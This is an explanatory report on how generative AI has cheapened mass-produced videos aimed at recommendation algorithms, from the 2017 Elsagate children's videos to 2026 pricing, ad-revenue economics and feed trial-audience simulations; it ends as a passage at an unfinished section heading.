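# Generative AI and mass-produced video made for recommendation algorithms, 2023–2026

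## Ranked feeds, their proxies and the Elsagate videos of 2017

Since 2023, generative AI (software that produces text, pictures, sound or video from a written request) has made it cheap to mass-produce videos for YouTube, Facebook and similar platforms. Many makers design these videos more for the software that recommends what to watch next than for any particular viewer, because they earn advertising money when that software shows their work widely. People were already making videos for recommendation software before the new tools existed. The best-known examples were the "Elsagate" videos, disturbing cartoons and skits with familiar characters, which YouTube recommended to small children until a scandal broke in 2017.

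In 2017 a mother found her three-year-old son watching "PAW Patrol Babies Pretend to Die Suicide by Annabelle Hypnotized" on YouTube Kids. In the video, a vehicle hit a light pole and several characters from the children's series *PAW Patrol* died, according to NPR (2017), which cited a New York Times report. An AI-generated video from some eight years later, "Vroom Vroom! Car Ride Song", was played almost 50,000 times in five months, according to Sullivan's *AI ‘Slop’ Is Flooding Children’s Media. Parents Should Be Very Alarmed* (2026). In it, two cartoon children sing about riding in a car. They float outside the moving car, ride backwards on its hood and sing that "red means stop, and green means right", according to Newser's *Kids Are Watching AI Misinfo 'at an Industrial Scale'* (2026).

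At a webinar on children's media, Brookings (2026) warned that AI-made videos look like any other children's entertainment to a parent or teacher who is not paying close attention. The BBC's *The disturbing YouTube videos that are tricking children* (2017) opened with nearly the same warning about a fake *Peppa Pig* cartoon.

### How a ranked feed chooses

A recommender system, or ranked feed, is software that chooses and orders what each viewer sees by predicting how that viewer will respond. On YouTube it fills the home page, the list of suggested videos beside the one playing, and the autoplay queue. In outline, the system first narrows the platform's uploads to a short list of candidates, based mostly on what this viewer and people with similar histories have watched. For each candidate, it estimates the chance of a click, the watch time that would follow, and the chance of a like, comment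 or share. It then ranks the candidates by a score that combines these estimates. The viewer's response becomes data for later predictions. A new upload has no history, so feeds commonly show it to a small trial audience first.

Suppose a feed can show either of two counting songs (the numbers here are invented). Of every hundred children who see the first song's thumbnail, five click and watch for an average of four minutes, or 20 minutes in total. The second song's thumbnail has a famous cartoon face on it, and ten children click and watch for an average of three minutes, or 30 in total. A feed that ranks by expected watch time would show the second song even if that song got the numbers in the wrong order, because the ranking uses only the minutes watched.

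Creators' income depends on much the same counts. YouTube shares advertising revenue with channels through the YouTube Partner Program, so channels earn more when they get more views with advertisements. TikTok's equivalent mainly rewards virality, with a threshold of 100,000 views in the past 30 days as of August 2026, according to *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026).

Clicks and watch time are proxies, measurable quantities that a system optimizes in place of something harder to measure. Here the goal is the value of a video to its viewer. For a four-year-old, that might mean being amused, learning something true, or at least not lying awake afterwards. The gap between proxy and goal is how far content that scores well on the proxy falls short of the goal. For example, when a child sings along to the end of the car song, it earns as much watch time as a correct song would.

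Watch time is some evidence of a video's value, since people tend to leave videos that bore them. Among videos made without the ranking in mind, long watching and real value would probably go together fairly often. That link weakens once makers learn what the ranking rewards, because they add whatever increases it, and only some of those additions improve the video. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s.

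### Pressure from the people who upload

How much it weakens depends partly on supply-side optimization pressure, which is how strongly makers have shaped and sifted the whole body of uploads to score well on the proxy. This pressure has three parts: how many variants makers produce, how quickly they learn what worked, and how much effort they put into gaming tricks, which are features that raise the proxy but make the video worse for the viewer.

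By November 2017, YouTube already had at least 17 million versions of the children's rhyme "Finger Family", according to *Something is wrong on the internet*, an essay by the artist and writer James Bridle. Carla Engelbrecht, who has made children's media for Netflix and Sesame Street, followed an AI channel called JoJoFunland that posted 7,770 videos between August 2025 and January 2026, or about one every half hour. They drew some 3.1 million views, or about 400 each. By comparison, Little Baby Bum, a nursery-rhyme channel in Bridle's essay, had 13 billion views from 515 videos, or roughly 25 million each. A maker can therefore produce thousands of videos and still reach few people with most of them. Whether that matters to the maker depends on how much each video costs to make.

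Even without AI, creators quickly learned what drew views. Davey Orgill, a father who ran a family video channel, saw live-action superhero skits, looked at their view counts and ordered costumes. Three weeks later, his new channel was getting 20 million views in 48 hours, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube’s Latest Bizarre Trend Has Adults Dressing Up In Spider-Man And Elsa* (2017). Orgill copied a format others had already tested, whereas AI channels can run their own tests. 张 (2026), in *AI垃圾视频泛滥影响儿童对真实世界认知*, an article for China's Science and Technology Daily, describes accounts that keep trying different covers, characters and image combinations, and use the view counts to select what the feed is more likely to recommend.

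Gaming tricks are the hardest of the three to identify, because a feature that raises views may also be good for viewers. The superhero skits, for example, had no dialogue. Phil Ranta, an executive at the network that represented several of the channels, told Tubefilter that international audiences liked this because they didn't need to know the language. Leaving out dialogue raises views and harms no one, whereas a title that promises nursery rhymes on a video about a burial misleads viewers.

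### The Elsagate videos

The name "Elsagate" joins Elsa, the heroine of Disney's *Frozen*, to "-gate", the usual suffix for scandals. Channels of this kind had existed since about 2014, and the press had noticed some of them well before the autumn of 2017. In March 2017 the BBC found hundreds of cartoons that placed well-known characters in frightening or crude situations. In a fake *Peppa Pig* episode, a dentist with a huge syringe pulled out Peppa's teeth to the sound of crying, and the three-year-old who was watching took it for the real programme. One channel with over 5 billion views had videos titled "FROZEN ELSA HUGE SNOT" and "BLOODY ELSA: Frozen Elsa's Arm is Broken by Spiderman". The BBC distinguished these from two milder sorts of imitation, parodies plainly meant for adults and unauthorised copies that raised only copyright concerns.

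The New York Times report came out on 4 November and Bridle's essay two days later. Bridle described videos of Peppa eating her father and drinking bleach, but spent as much time on videos that were merely strange. In one nonviolent video from the "Wrong Heads" series, characters from Disney's *Aladdin* swap heads while the Finger Family song plays. A girl from a different film cries when a head lands on the wrong body and cheers when it lands on the right one. Bridle guessed that some harmless original had made children laugh and climbed the rankings, and that other makers then combined its elements with those of other popular videos.

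A man who gave his name only as Eric told Tubefilter that he and some friends in Canada ran Webs & Tiaras, a channel of adults in Spider-Man and Elsa costumes, and three sister channels, with no larger company behind them. Webs & Tiaras was drawing more than 100 million views a week. None of the producers the BBC approached agreed to an interview. The New York Times traced one channel of counterfeit cartoons to a website registered in Ho Chi Minh City, where a man said that a team of about 100 people was producing the videos. A friend of Bridle's who worked in digital video thought half a dozen people, maybe more, could run the kind of studio that made the animations.

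The methods were cheap and easy to copy:

- **Keyword-stuffed titles.** A typical one reads "BURIED ALIVE Outdoor Playground Finger Family Song Nursery Rhymes Animation Education Learning Video". Bridle explained that makers strung popular terms together to capture search results, places in the sidebar and the autoplay queue.
- **Borrowed characters.** Peppa or Elsa on the cover tells a parent that a professional company has checked the contents. An imitator gets the benefit of that trust without doing the checking.
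- **Template animation.** Studios reused ready-made character models, libraries of recorded movement and stock audio, and revised the results over and over. Bridle's friend added that length seemed to be one of the things YouTube's system rewarded.
- **Live actors.** Costumes, royalty-free music and poor special effects were enough. In one skit Catwoman tries to kill Elsa with a poisonous gumball.

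Children reached the videos through search and suggestions. When a child or parent typed "Peppa Pig", the search returned whatever had those words in its title or tags, and YouTube then suggested more. Parents said the worrying material often turned up among these suggestions, according to Western Sydney University's *The way your children watch YouTube is not that surprising*. The makers of Toy Monster, one of Eric's channels, likewise said that most of its views came from suggested videos and few from subscriptions, Tubefilter reported. Autoplay also led children to the videos, some of which got into YouTube Kids.

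The evidence from that year is weak in places. Bridle believed that bots had made, watched and commented on a huge number of the videos, which would make the view counts unreliable. Eric denied using bots, and Toy Monster attributed the gibberish in its comments to small children hitting the keyboard. No evidence of bots emerged on those channels, though outsiders had no good way to check. Bridle also inferred automation from the titles but conceded that nobody could tell where it began and ended. The essay's only description of a studio is of people at work.

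It is also unclear whether the ranking favoured the worst material. Tubefilter noted that when some superhero channels turned to scenes with feces or sexual overtones, a handful of the videos passed a million views but most drew only tens of thousands, far fewer than the tamer Webs & Tiaras. But the crude cartoon channel drew 5 billion views. The events of 2017 do show that ranking by clicks and watch time did not keep disturbing videos away from children.

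In late November, YouTube's Johanna Wright announced in *5 ways we’re toughening our approach to protect families on YouTube* that the company had closed over 50 channels in a week, removed thousands of videos and, since June, taken advertisements off about 3.5 million.

All of this happened without generative AI. People wrote the titles, wore the costumes and assembled the stock models. A ranked feed, advertising money and fairly cheap labour were enough to fill YouTube with videos that scored well but were bad for children. The episode is therefore the baseline for any claim about AI, and the existence of bad AI-made children's videos today does not by itself show that anything has got worse. Some of the content has hardly changed. Android Authority, citing an investigation by Wired, described AI-made body horror with Minions and Thomas the Tank Engine. The work of making the videos has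 changed a great deal. Bloomberg's *YouTube Creators Find a New Consumer for AI Slop* (2025) describes an instructor who got children's lyrics from ChatGPT, pasted them into a video generator and had a finished animation minutes later.

### What people mean by AI slop

AI slop is most usefully defined as low-quality AI-generated content that people make in bulk to collect views. Published definitions differ, which affects any count. The Cambridge Dictionary's entry of June 2025 covers very low-quality material on the internet, especially when AI created it. That definition also allows for human work, so much of Elsagate would qualify. Fortune (2026), reporting on an open letter to YouTube from child advocates, used the word for "low-quality, algorithmically produced videos", which would exclude the Elsagate videos of people in costumes. Li and Banks review scholars including Stanusch and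 colleagues, who stress that such content is cheap, easy and fast to make. Shaib and colleagues, who studied text, rate the usefulness and accuracy of the information and the quality of the style, and they found that slop is a matter of degree.

To find out what ordinary users mean by "AI slop," Li and Banks collected 516 posts and comments containing the phrase from six Reddit forums, dated January 2023 to October 2025, and sorted what people said into themes. The most common theme, with 305 instances, was complaints about defects in the content itself, such as fused bodies, cruelty to animals, nonsensical plots and false facts. Another 110 instances concerned platforms that keep recommending such content, including to users who had clicked "not interested" hundreds of times and seen no difference. Various kinds of resistance accounted for 103. The remaining 80 were about entertainment,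 mostly from people who enjoyed what they saw.

Li and Banks derive from this a definition of slop with three conditions beyond being AI-generated: audiences contest the content, it has "constitutional defects", and "platform logics" such as payment for views enable it. The first condition is hard to apply to videos for toddlers, who contest very little. The list of defects includes 35 instances in which users objected to the AI origin itself, however the result looked. One poster reluctantly agreed that the Elsagate videos had shown artistry and effort by comparison. Researchers who treat AI origin as a defect will count every AI-generated video as slop, far more than if they counted only those with visible faults. The totals are weak evidence of wider public opinion, since some of the forums exist to collect AI failures and every post in the sample already used a dismissive label.

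Engagement bait, a separate idea, means posts designed to provoke likes, comments or shares regardless of the posts' worth. The term describes a post's purpose, so it applies equally to a handwritten plea to "share if you love your mother" and to an AI picture with the same caption. An AI-made video that plays for an hour in a nursery while nobody touches the screen may be slop without being engagement bait. The tactic works because feeds treat a like or a share as a sign of interest, which Li and Banks point out assumes that the signal is sincere. Even hostile comments can be welcome. Garilao, an AI video maker whose channel had nearly 500 million views, told Ruwitch (2025) that comments calling his work slop used to bother him. He now answers them with a heart and thanks people for the engagement.

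### Three claims that need separate evidence

Much of the alarm about AI video combines three separate claims. The first is that there are more machine-made videos, which can be settled by counting uploads, given an agreed definition. The second is that the gap between proxy and goal has widened, so that at a given level of clicks and watch time, the top-ranked videos are worth less to the viewer than those of 2017 were. The third is that viewers are worse off, for example because children learn less, pick up dangerous ideas or have more nightmares.

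Any of these can be true without the others. If an AI-made nursery rhyme replaces an equally poor one from a template studio, the number of machine-made videos goes up but the gap doesn't change. If the winning videos get worse but platforms keep most of them away from children, the gap widens and children may be no worse off. Children can also come to more harm without any change in the gap, by watching more hours of the same material. Testing for a wider gap requires comparing what feeds showed then and now by the same standard of value, and some reason to think that cheap generation, rather than a change in the ranking or in viewing habits, made the difference.

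## What a mass-produced video costs and what it earns

If cheap generation changed what feeds show, it did so by changing which videos are worth making. In 2017, the maker of a children's video had to pay someone or spend hours on almost every step from idea to upload. Software now does most of those steps for a few cents or a few dollars.

### From topic to upload

Software helped people choose topics long before generative AI. In *After One-Click Video*, Zou and Xu (2026) describe Demand Media, which used algorithms to find search terms with high advertising prices and paid freelancers $15 to $20 for each piece on them. By 2009 it was producing more than 4,000 articles and videos a day. Some Elsagate makers, such as Orgill, copied what was already popular, as some AI video makers do now. Garilao told Ruwitch that his earnings jumped in May 2025 because he had put "Italian brainrot" characters,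 such as a shark in Nike sneakers, into his cat videos. He still made that choice himself, though copying a trend takes little thought.

In 2017 somebody wrote the words for a video or took them from a well-known nursery rhyme. A language model now writes them for almost nothing. Google charges $2.50 per million tokens (word fragments) of output from one of its cheaper models, according to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. At that rate, a 1,000-token song lyric costs a quarter of a cent.

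Making the pictures took the most labour. The Elsagate studios animated ready-made character models or filmed actors in costumes. In 2023 and 2024 image generators could replace the artist, but they produced stills, which the maker then had to animate with pans, zooms or a separate tool. Kate Knibbs's Wired article *Your Kid May Already Be Watching AI-Generated Videos on YouTube* (2024) covers the tutorials that taught this method and some of the early children's channels.

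Text-to-video models, which generate video from a written description, became a practical substitute in 2025. Google's Veo 2 produced silent clips, and Veo 3 added speech and sound effects. By November 2026 built-in sound was standard and clips usually ran for 15 to 30 seconds, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026). Keeping a character's face the same from one clip to the next had been a persistent problem. Google says its newest model, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, handles this better and lets users change one element of a clip without altering the rest. One use Google suggests is making variants of a video for different audiences, according to Oberoi's *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026). A maker can use the same feature to test which version a feed recommends more.

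In 2017, makers of mass-produced videos used royalty-free music and stock audio, and many of their skits had no speech. Now a synthetic voice can read the script if the video model hasn't already generated speech. Google Cloud charges eight cents to generate a complete song of up to three minutes.

Someone then had to join the pieces in an editing program. Developers' own software can now request clips and chain them into longer videos, according to *Google pairs Nano Banana update with video API*. The last step, uploading, could be automated even in 2017, because YouTube already accepted uploads from outside programs. Titles and tags took more work, but a language model can now write a different set for each of a thousand videos.

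### Explainers that a program draws

A method of making videos without a video model spread in autumn 2026. Anthropic released its language model Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and users found that it could write a program that draws an explainer video frame by frame. The maker runs the program to get a video of moving diagrams and text, and corrects it by editing the program and running it again. One week after the release, the newsletter Latent Space wrote that such explainers had "taken over the timeline". People soon got similar results from other leading models.

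Zou and Xu measured the effect at their own studio, which has made professional short videos for more than ten years. The team used to spend five days on a five-minute science video with mainly animated graphics. With the new method, they make three to five a day, 15 to 25 times as many as before, and Zou still checks every video. If they skip the checks and aim only for videos that look good, they can make twenty a day, about 100 times the old rate.

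These figures are self-reported by one studio, for a kind of video that is unusually well suited to being made with code. A cartoon with recurring characters would probably gain less. The difference between five videos a day and twenty comes entirely from skipping the checks. Because the tools are so cheap, paying someone to look for mistakes is the main expense left to cut. At an illustrative wage of $150 a day, the labour for one video falls from $750 under the old method to between $30 and $50 with checks, and to $7.50 without them.

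### The price of a second

Companies that sell access to video models mostly charge per second of output. In August 2026, Google Cloud listed Veo 3.1 at $0.40 a second with sound, and $0.60 in 4K. Two faster versions cost $0.10 and $0.05 a second with sound at 720p, an ordinary resolution for a phone. In June, xAI listed *grok-imagine-video* at $0.05 a second at 480p and $0.07 at 720p.

Prices fell again in the autumn, when Google released Omni 1.2 Flash on 5 November and cut its rate by 30%, as Nangia (2026) announced in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*. The previous version cost about $0.10 a second at 720p, according to TechRepublic's *Google Upgrades Gemini AI Video*. TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, which drew on Google's pricing page, lists the new one at about $0.07 a second, or $0.023 at 360p.

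Chinese companies are in a price war. Shengshu launched its Vidu Q4 model in October at prices starting from 0.09 yuan a second, a little over one US cent, according to 光锥智能's *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了* (2026). On 25 November the start-up Sand.ai released MAGI-2, which makes 30-second 1080p clips with sound for 0.5 yuan a second, or about seven US cents. 界面's *Sand.ai发布MAGI-2，1080P每秒0.5元* (2026) put that at a tenth of the price of Seedance 2.5, a leading rival, while 自由時報's *AI影片生成再掀價格戰！MAGI-2一次生成30秒 費用不到Seedance 2.5的六分之一* (2026) put it at less than a sixth.

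Google cut the price of Veo 3 from $0.75 to $0.40 a second, according to Neowin's *Google Veo 3 and Veo 3 Fast models get a price cut*. A low price doesn't always mean poor quality. *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* reported that xAI's Grok Imagine 1.0 cost $4.20 a minute and ranked first at its launch in a test where people compared clips without knowing which model had made them.

Some makers pay nothing to generate video. In May 2026 Google, which runs YouTube, began offering its Omni Flash model free in YouTube Shorts, the platform's feed of short vertical videos, and in the YouTube Create app, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni*. Some good models also have open weights, so anyone can download them and pay only for the computing.

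Some of these prices may not last. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the hardware time for one eight-second clip at 720p costs between $0.30 and $1.20 at market rates. At seven cents a second, such a clip sells for $0.56, which is within that range. At Vidu Q4's lowest price, eight seconds sells for about ten cents, which is below it. Either that model needs much less computing, perhaps because the lowest price buys a lower resolution, or its owner is selling at a loss to win customers.

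### Against conventional animation

At $0.07 a second, a three-minute children's video costs $12.60 to generate. Making it as a slideshow costs about 44 cents at Google Cloud's prices for eighteen stills at two cents each, a song and the lyrics.

In a comparison that circulated when Veo 2 went on sale, a Google DeepMind researcher set its price of $0.50 a second against the roughly $32,000 a second that *Avengers: Endgame* had cost, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind sets pricing for Veo 2 AI video generation*. Children's television is a closer comparison for nursery rhymes. Its animation costs very roughly $10,000 a minute, with wide variation, so three minutes might cost $30,000. Even that overstates the saving for the people who fill YouTube, since the Elsagate makers never paid television prices. If six people in a template studio each earned $50 a day and together finished one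 video a day (these numbers are invented), a video would cost $300 in wages. Generation is thousands of times cheaper than television animation but perhaps only tens of times cheaper than the sort of studio behind the 2017 videos.

The price per second also excludes discarded footage. Generated clips often have defects, such as a sixth finger or a character whose clothes change, and the maker pays for those clips too. At $0.07 per second, a maker who keeps one take in four pays $0.28 per usable second, or about $50 for the three-minute video. A maker who uses every take pays $12.60. Accepting defects therefore cuts the cost by about the same proportion as the labour saving that Zou and Xu found.

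### How many clips people generate

Coignion and colleagues estimate that people generate 6.2 to 9.5 billion AI video clips a year as of 2026. They needed the number to work out the industry's electricity use, and had to piece it together because no company publishes a complete count.

They began with two services they could observe directly. Over 54 days, shortly before OpenAI closed its video service Sora, they recorded 3.3 million videos in Sora's public feed, a rate of 22 million a year. They also followed a counter on the homepage of HeyGen, another video service, for 90 days, which implied 111 million a year. They then added figures disclosed by six other companies, converted to annual rates. Veo in Google's Flow app came to about 660 million and the Chinese model Kling to about 360 million.

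Grok Imagine contributes about 3.8 billion, or some 60% of the lower total. The researchers extrapolated that figure from a single month. xAI reported 1.245 billion clips in the 30 days before 2 February 2026, which the researchers divided by four, since the service renders about four versions of each request, and then scaled up to a year. If that month was unusually busy, the lower total could be too high by a billion or more. It could also be too low, because it leaves out several services that grew during 2026 and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which publishes no figures. The upper total of 9.5 billion includes allowances for some of these, including about a billion clips for ByteDance, which the researchers estimated by analogy with its competitors.

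The estimate counts the clips people generated, not the clips they uploaded. Many clips never leave the app, and a single upload may contain dozens. The total is close to YouTube's roughly 7.3 billion uploads a year, but it amounts to only about 1% as much footage, because the average generated clip lasts about 6.5 seconds and the average YouTube video in a random sample lasts about ten minutes. The estimate also leaves out slideshows, talking avatars and explainers drawn by programs. It is good evidence that making clips is now a mass activity, but a poor guide to how much of any feed they fill.

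### What views earn

Zou and Xu note that the YouTube Partner Program gives channels 55% of net advertising revenue on ordinary long videos. Advertisements on Shorts run between videos in the feed, so YouTube pools the revenue, sets some aside for music rights and divides the rest among channels according to their share of views. When the scheme began in February 2023, channels kept 45% of their allotted portion. YouTube publishes no fixed rate for Shorts, but creators commonly report revenue of a few cents per thousand views. Long videos usually earn far more, often dollars per thousand views.

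Videos for children earn less per view than other videos. In 2019 YouTube paid $170 million to settle a case with US regulators over children's privacy, and since January 2020 it has not shown personalised advertisements on videos marked as made for children. Advertisements that match the subject of the video can still run, but advertisers generally pay less for them. Creators have to mark their own videos, so someone who leaves a nursery rhyme unmarked may earn more from it until YouTube notices.

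A new channel also earns no advertising money at first. Under YouTube's 2023 rules, it needed 1,000 subscribers and either 4,000 hours of viewing in a year or 10 million Shorts views in 90 days to qualify. At five cents per thousand, those 10 million views would have been worth $500. Ruwitch reported that YouTube also bars channels from earning money on "repetitive" content, which is a risk for anyone making videos in bulk. Some makers have other income, such as the bonuses Facebook has paid for popular posts.

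More uploads don't by themselves bring in more advertising, because viewers' time is limited. TikTok had a similar problem with the $200 million fund it set up for American creators in 2020, which it split by share of views. As more creators joined, the well-known science video maker Hank Green reported that his pay had fallen from about 5 cents to 2.5 cents per thousand views. TikTok closed the fund in December 2023. YouTube's payments depend on advertising sales, so they aren't capped in the same way, but a large number of new videos would still divide much the same viewing time among more channels.

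That income is also very unequal. Zou and Xu cite a 2018 analysis by Mathias Bärtl, in which the top 3% of YouTube channels received more than 85% of views. About 96.5% of YouTubers who wanted to live on advertising could not have earned enough from it to reach the US poverty line.

### When a clip pays for itself

A video covers its cost once its views reach 1,000 times the cost, divided by the revenue per thousand views. At an illustrative $0.05 per thousand views, a clip that cost $2 needs 40,000 views, and one that cost $1,000 needs 20 million.

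Few clips earn close to the average, so each upload is like a lottery ticket. Suppose one clip in a hundred earns $300, which would take six million views at that rate, and the other ninety-nine earn nothing. The average income is then $3 a clip. A maker who spends $2 on each clip gains $1 per clip on average, while one who spends $1,000 loses $997. With $1,000, the first maker can post 500 clips and expect five winners, earning $1,500 in total. The chance that none of the 500 wins is under 1%, compared with 37% for 100 clips, so posting more clips also makes income steadier.

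A $2 clip is possible at current prices. The table shows the cost of 30 seconds of video when the maker keeps the first take, and the number of views needed to cover it at $0.05 per thousand.

| Model | Price per second | Cost of 30 seconds | Views to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3, before its price cut | $0.75 | $22.50 | 450,000 |
| Veo 3.1 | $0.40 | $12.00 | 240,000 |
| Omni 1.2 Flash or Grok Imagine, 720p | $0.07 | $2.10 | 42,000 |
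| Veo 3.1 Lite, 720p | $0.05 | $1.50 | 30,000 |
| Omni 1.2 Flash, 360p | $0.023 | $0.69 | 13,800 |
| Vidu Q4, lowest price | about $0.013 | about $0.40 | about 8,000 |

At an average income of $3 a clip, clips made with the models in the first two rows lose money and the rest make a profit, but the margins are thin. A maker who keeps one take in four at $0.07 a second spends $8.40 a clip and loses $5.40 on average. If revenue halves to 2.5 cents, as Green's did on TikTok, average income falls to $1.50, and a maker paying $0.07 a second loses money even when the first take is usable. The hit rate of one in a hundred is also invented, and it would presumably fall as more people make these videos.

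Average views per video vary widely between channels. Little Baby Bum's nursery rhymes averaged roughly 25 million views each, enough to cover the cost of a $1,000 video even at five cents per thousand views. JoJoFunland's AI videos averaged about 400. At the same rate, all 7,770 of them would have earned about $155, or two cents each, and no model in the table is that cheap. Even at $1 per thousand views, they would have earned only 40 cents each, roughly the cost of the slideshow. A channel like that makes financial sense only if its tools are free or nearly free, or if its owner is still waiting for a hit.

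Cheap generation has made it rational to post many videos that almost nobody watches, a strategy that would probably have lost money when each video took a studio a day to make. Expensive videos can still be profitable for a channel that reliably draws millions of views.

### Selling the method

Some people earn money by teaching others to mass-produce videos. Knibbs described early tutorials in 2024, and Bloomberg reported on an instructor in 2025. After September 2026, the same trade developed around code-generated explainers. Zou and Xu found tutorials and "skill packs", ready-made instructions for a language model, on all the platforms.

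A tutorial earns its maker advertising money like any other video, and it can also advertise a paid course. This income doesn't depend on whether the pupils succeed. Suppose 1,000 people each pay $50 for a course and then post ten clips that cost $2 each, and every clip has the same one-in-a-hundred chance of earning $300. The teacher takes in $50,000. The pupils spend $20,000 on clips and earn about $30,000 back, so after paying for the course they have lost about $40,000 as a group. About 904 of them will have earned nothing, but the other 96 will have had at least one hit, and the teacher can use their truthful success stories in the next advertisement.

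This makes the earnings quoted in tutorials weak evidence of what the work usually pays, even when the screenshots are real. But the tutorial trade still increases the supply of videos, because a pupil who loses money might upload ten before giving up, and new pupils then do the same.

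## How feeds choose among many more uploads

A maker who posts 500 clips hoping for five hits relies on a feed to find those five. Feeds mostly do this by showing clips to people and recording how they respond, which takes up viewers' time. Cheap generation has multiplied the clips without increasing the time viewers have to watch them.

### Trial audiences

Platforms test new uploads on trial audiences because these videos have no viewing history, which engineers call the cold-start problem. Instagram's *Helping creators of all sizes break through* (2025) describes the process for reels (short videos). Instagram first shows a new reel to some followers and to a small group of other people who seem likely to enjoy it. It then shows the reels that do best with this group to a slightly wider audience, and repeats the process with wider audiences. A reel that does poorly at any stage stops spreading.

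Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube, explained in September 2026 that the system ranks candidate videos for a viewer each time they open the app, rather than sending a video out to an audience, according to PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*. It also learns separately how different groups respond, so a video that subscribers ignore can still spread among other viewers. For a new channel, the system matches the video's topic to viewers' interests and stops showing the video if no interested audience emerges. Todd Sherman, who led the Shorts product, had earlier described finding a "seed audience", after which traffic may grow or taper off, according to ETCentric's *YouTube Unravels Shorts, Demystifying Discovery Algorithm*. True Future Media's *Understanding the YouTube Shorts algorithm* points out that YouTube has never said every Short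 goes through test batches of a fixed size, although many creators believe this.

*Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google engineers reserved one recommendation slot for new videos with few views, on a platform with billions of users. For each viewer, a program picked 50 new videos whose features suggested the viewer would like them. A filter removed any that already had enough views for the main system to judge. A quick scoring program then cut the list to ten, using an estimate of how often people clicked on each video and stayed for at least ten seconds. It gave videos with uncertain estimates some chance of making the list, since a video with few views may be better than its estimate suggests. Finally, a slower and more accurate program chose the one to show.

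Over a month, 7.2% more videos passed 1,000 impressions (showings in somebody's feed) a day than in a comparison group without the slot. Total viewing time fell by 0.12%, while time spent on small creators' videos rose by 5.5%. Creators also uploaded more, and the increase grew as the experiment went on. A feed that gives every newcomer a chance therefore encourages people to post more. Platforms accept the small loss of viewing time because trials give them more videos worth recommending. Another Google study, *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023), found that this improves viewers' experience in the long run.

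Dropping weak items early also helps. When engineers at the shopping company Alibaba switched off the rule that ends promotion for poorly performing new products, the click rate on new products fell by more than 6% and the number of hits by more than 11%, according to *AliBoost* (2025).

### What a trial costs in attention

Small trials are unreliable. If half of all potential viewers would finish a video, a trial with 100 of them will show a completion rate between 45% and 55% about two times in three. With ten viewers, that range widens to 34% to 66%, which is too wide to reliably distinguish the video from a much better or much worse one. In *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) found that a new short video's first few hundred impressions quickly change estimates of how many viewers it satisfies.

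Zou and Xu put a ceiling on what a platform can learn this way. Each new upload, they argue, yields on average at most

cεX/N

bits of information about its quality. X can be read as the number of views on the platform in a day, and ε as the share of them that go to untested videos, so εX is the number of trial views. N is the number of new uploads, and c is the average information that one trial view yields. A platform with a billion views a day that spends 10% of them on trials has 100 million trial views. Those are enough to give a million uploads 100 viewers each, or ten million uploads ten each.

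When uploads multiply, a platform can keep the total number of trial views fixed and learn less about each video, or keep each video's trial the same size and spend more of viewers' time on untested videos. Zou and Xu start from a platform where untested videos take up 10% of viewing. If uploads grow tenfold and the trials don't shrink, untested videos take up all viewing.

YouTube may have more room than that. It reports more than 200 billion Shorts views and 20 million uploads of all kinds a day, according to True Future Media. Showing every upload to 100 viewers as a first trial would take two billion views, or 1% of the Shorts total. Uploads would have to grow a hundredfold before first trials used up all Shorts views, although many of those views last only a second or two and give the feed little information. By Coignion and colleagues' estimate, YouTube's uploads would only roughly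 double if people posted every AI clip they generate to YouTube as a separate video. Some kinds of video, such as animated explainers, could grow much faster.

### When good videos become rare

Zou and Xu also expect good videos to become a smaller share of uploads, because better tools don't create more people with something to say. To show the effect, they imagine a trial that promotes 90% of good videos and 10% of mediocre ones. If g is the share of uploads that are good, Bayes' theorem gives the share of promoted videos that are good as

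0.9g / (0.9g + 0.1(1 − g)).

If 50 of 1,000 uploads are good (5%), the trial promotes 45 good videos and 95 mediocre ones, so about 32% of the promoted videos are good. If uploads grow to 100,000 while the number of good ones stays at 50 (0.05%), the trial still promotes 45 good videos but also 9,995 mediocre ones, so under 0.5% of the promoted videos are good.

They overstate the case when they conclude that even very accurate trials can't make up for this. A second trial of the same accuracy, with new viewers, would cut the 9,995 mediocre videos to about 1,000. A third would leave about 100, alongside 36 good ones, so 27% of the remaining videos would be good. Because few videos get that far, the two extra trials would add only about 11% to the number of trial views. But repeating the trial works only if the mediocre videos passed by luck. A video that passed because of a misleading cover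 will probably pass again.

Zou and Xu's simulation has three rounds of trials, which start with 100, 500 and 2,500 viewers per video. This staged design is common, and the simulated platform in *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) also promotes successful videos to a stage of about 500 impressions. In Zou and Xu's simulation, the total number of trial views in each round stays fixed as uploads grow. Good videos begin as 5% of uploads and don't increase in number. With up to three times as many uploads, almost everything that reaches the top pool is still good. At ten times, good videos make up only about 12% of the pool, and at 100 times about 0.1%.

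In another run, Zou and Xu assumed that makers had tuned all the added videos just well enough to pass on the metrics the trials measure. With three times as many uploads, good videos made up about 7% of the top pool, compared with nearly all of it in the untuned run. This comparison is more informative than the hundredfold case because it holds the number of uploads constant. It suggests that the kind of videos added matters more than the number. Longer trials wouldn't help, since they would only measure the misleading metric more precisely.

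All the parameters are illustrative. Zou and Xu make videos themselves, and they base their description of trial pools on their own work, without data from any platform. They modelled growth of up to a hundredfold because their own studio could speed up by roughly that much if it skipped its checks, but this is not a forecast of total uploads. When they halved and doubled each parameter in turn, good videos fell below half of the top pool at growth multiples ranging from about three to about forty. When they doubled three parameters at once in the platform's favour, this happened at multiples between 50 and nearly 200, though viewers then had to spend 20% of their time on trials.

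The simulated platform also splits its trial views evenly among all uploads, which a sensible platform wouldn't do. In one run, the number of good videos grows a hundredfold along with everything else, but they make up only about 10% of the top pool because each upload gets about one viewer in the first round. The platform could instead pick one upload in a hundred at random and give proper trials only to those. The top pool would then be almost entirely good videos, as it was before uploads grew, but the makers of the other 99% would get no viewers. Random picking wouldn't help if the number of good videos had stayed the same, because the sample would include hardly any of them.

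### Picking the best of many variants

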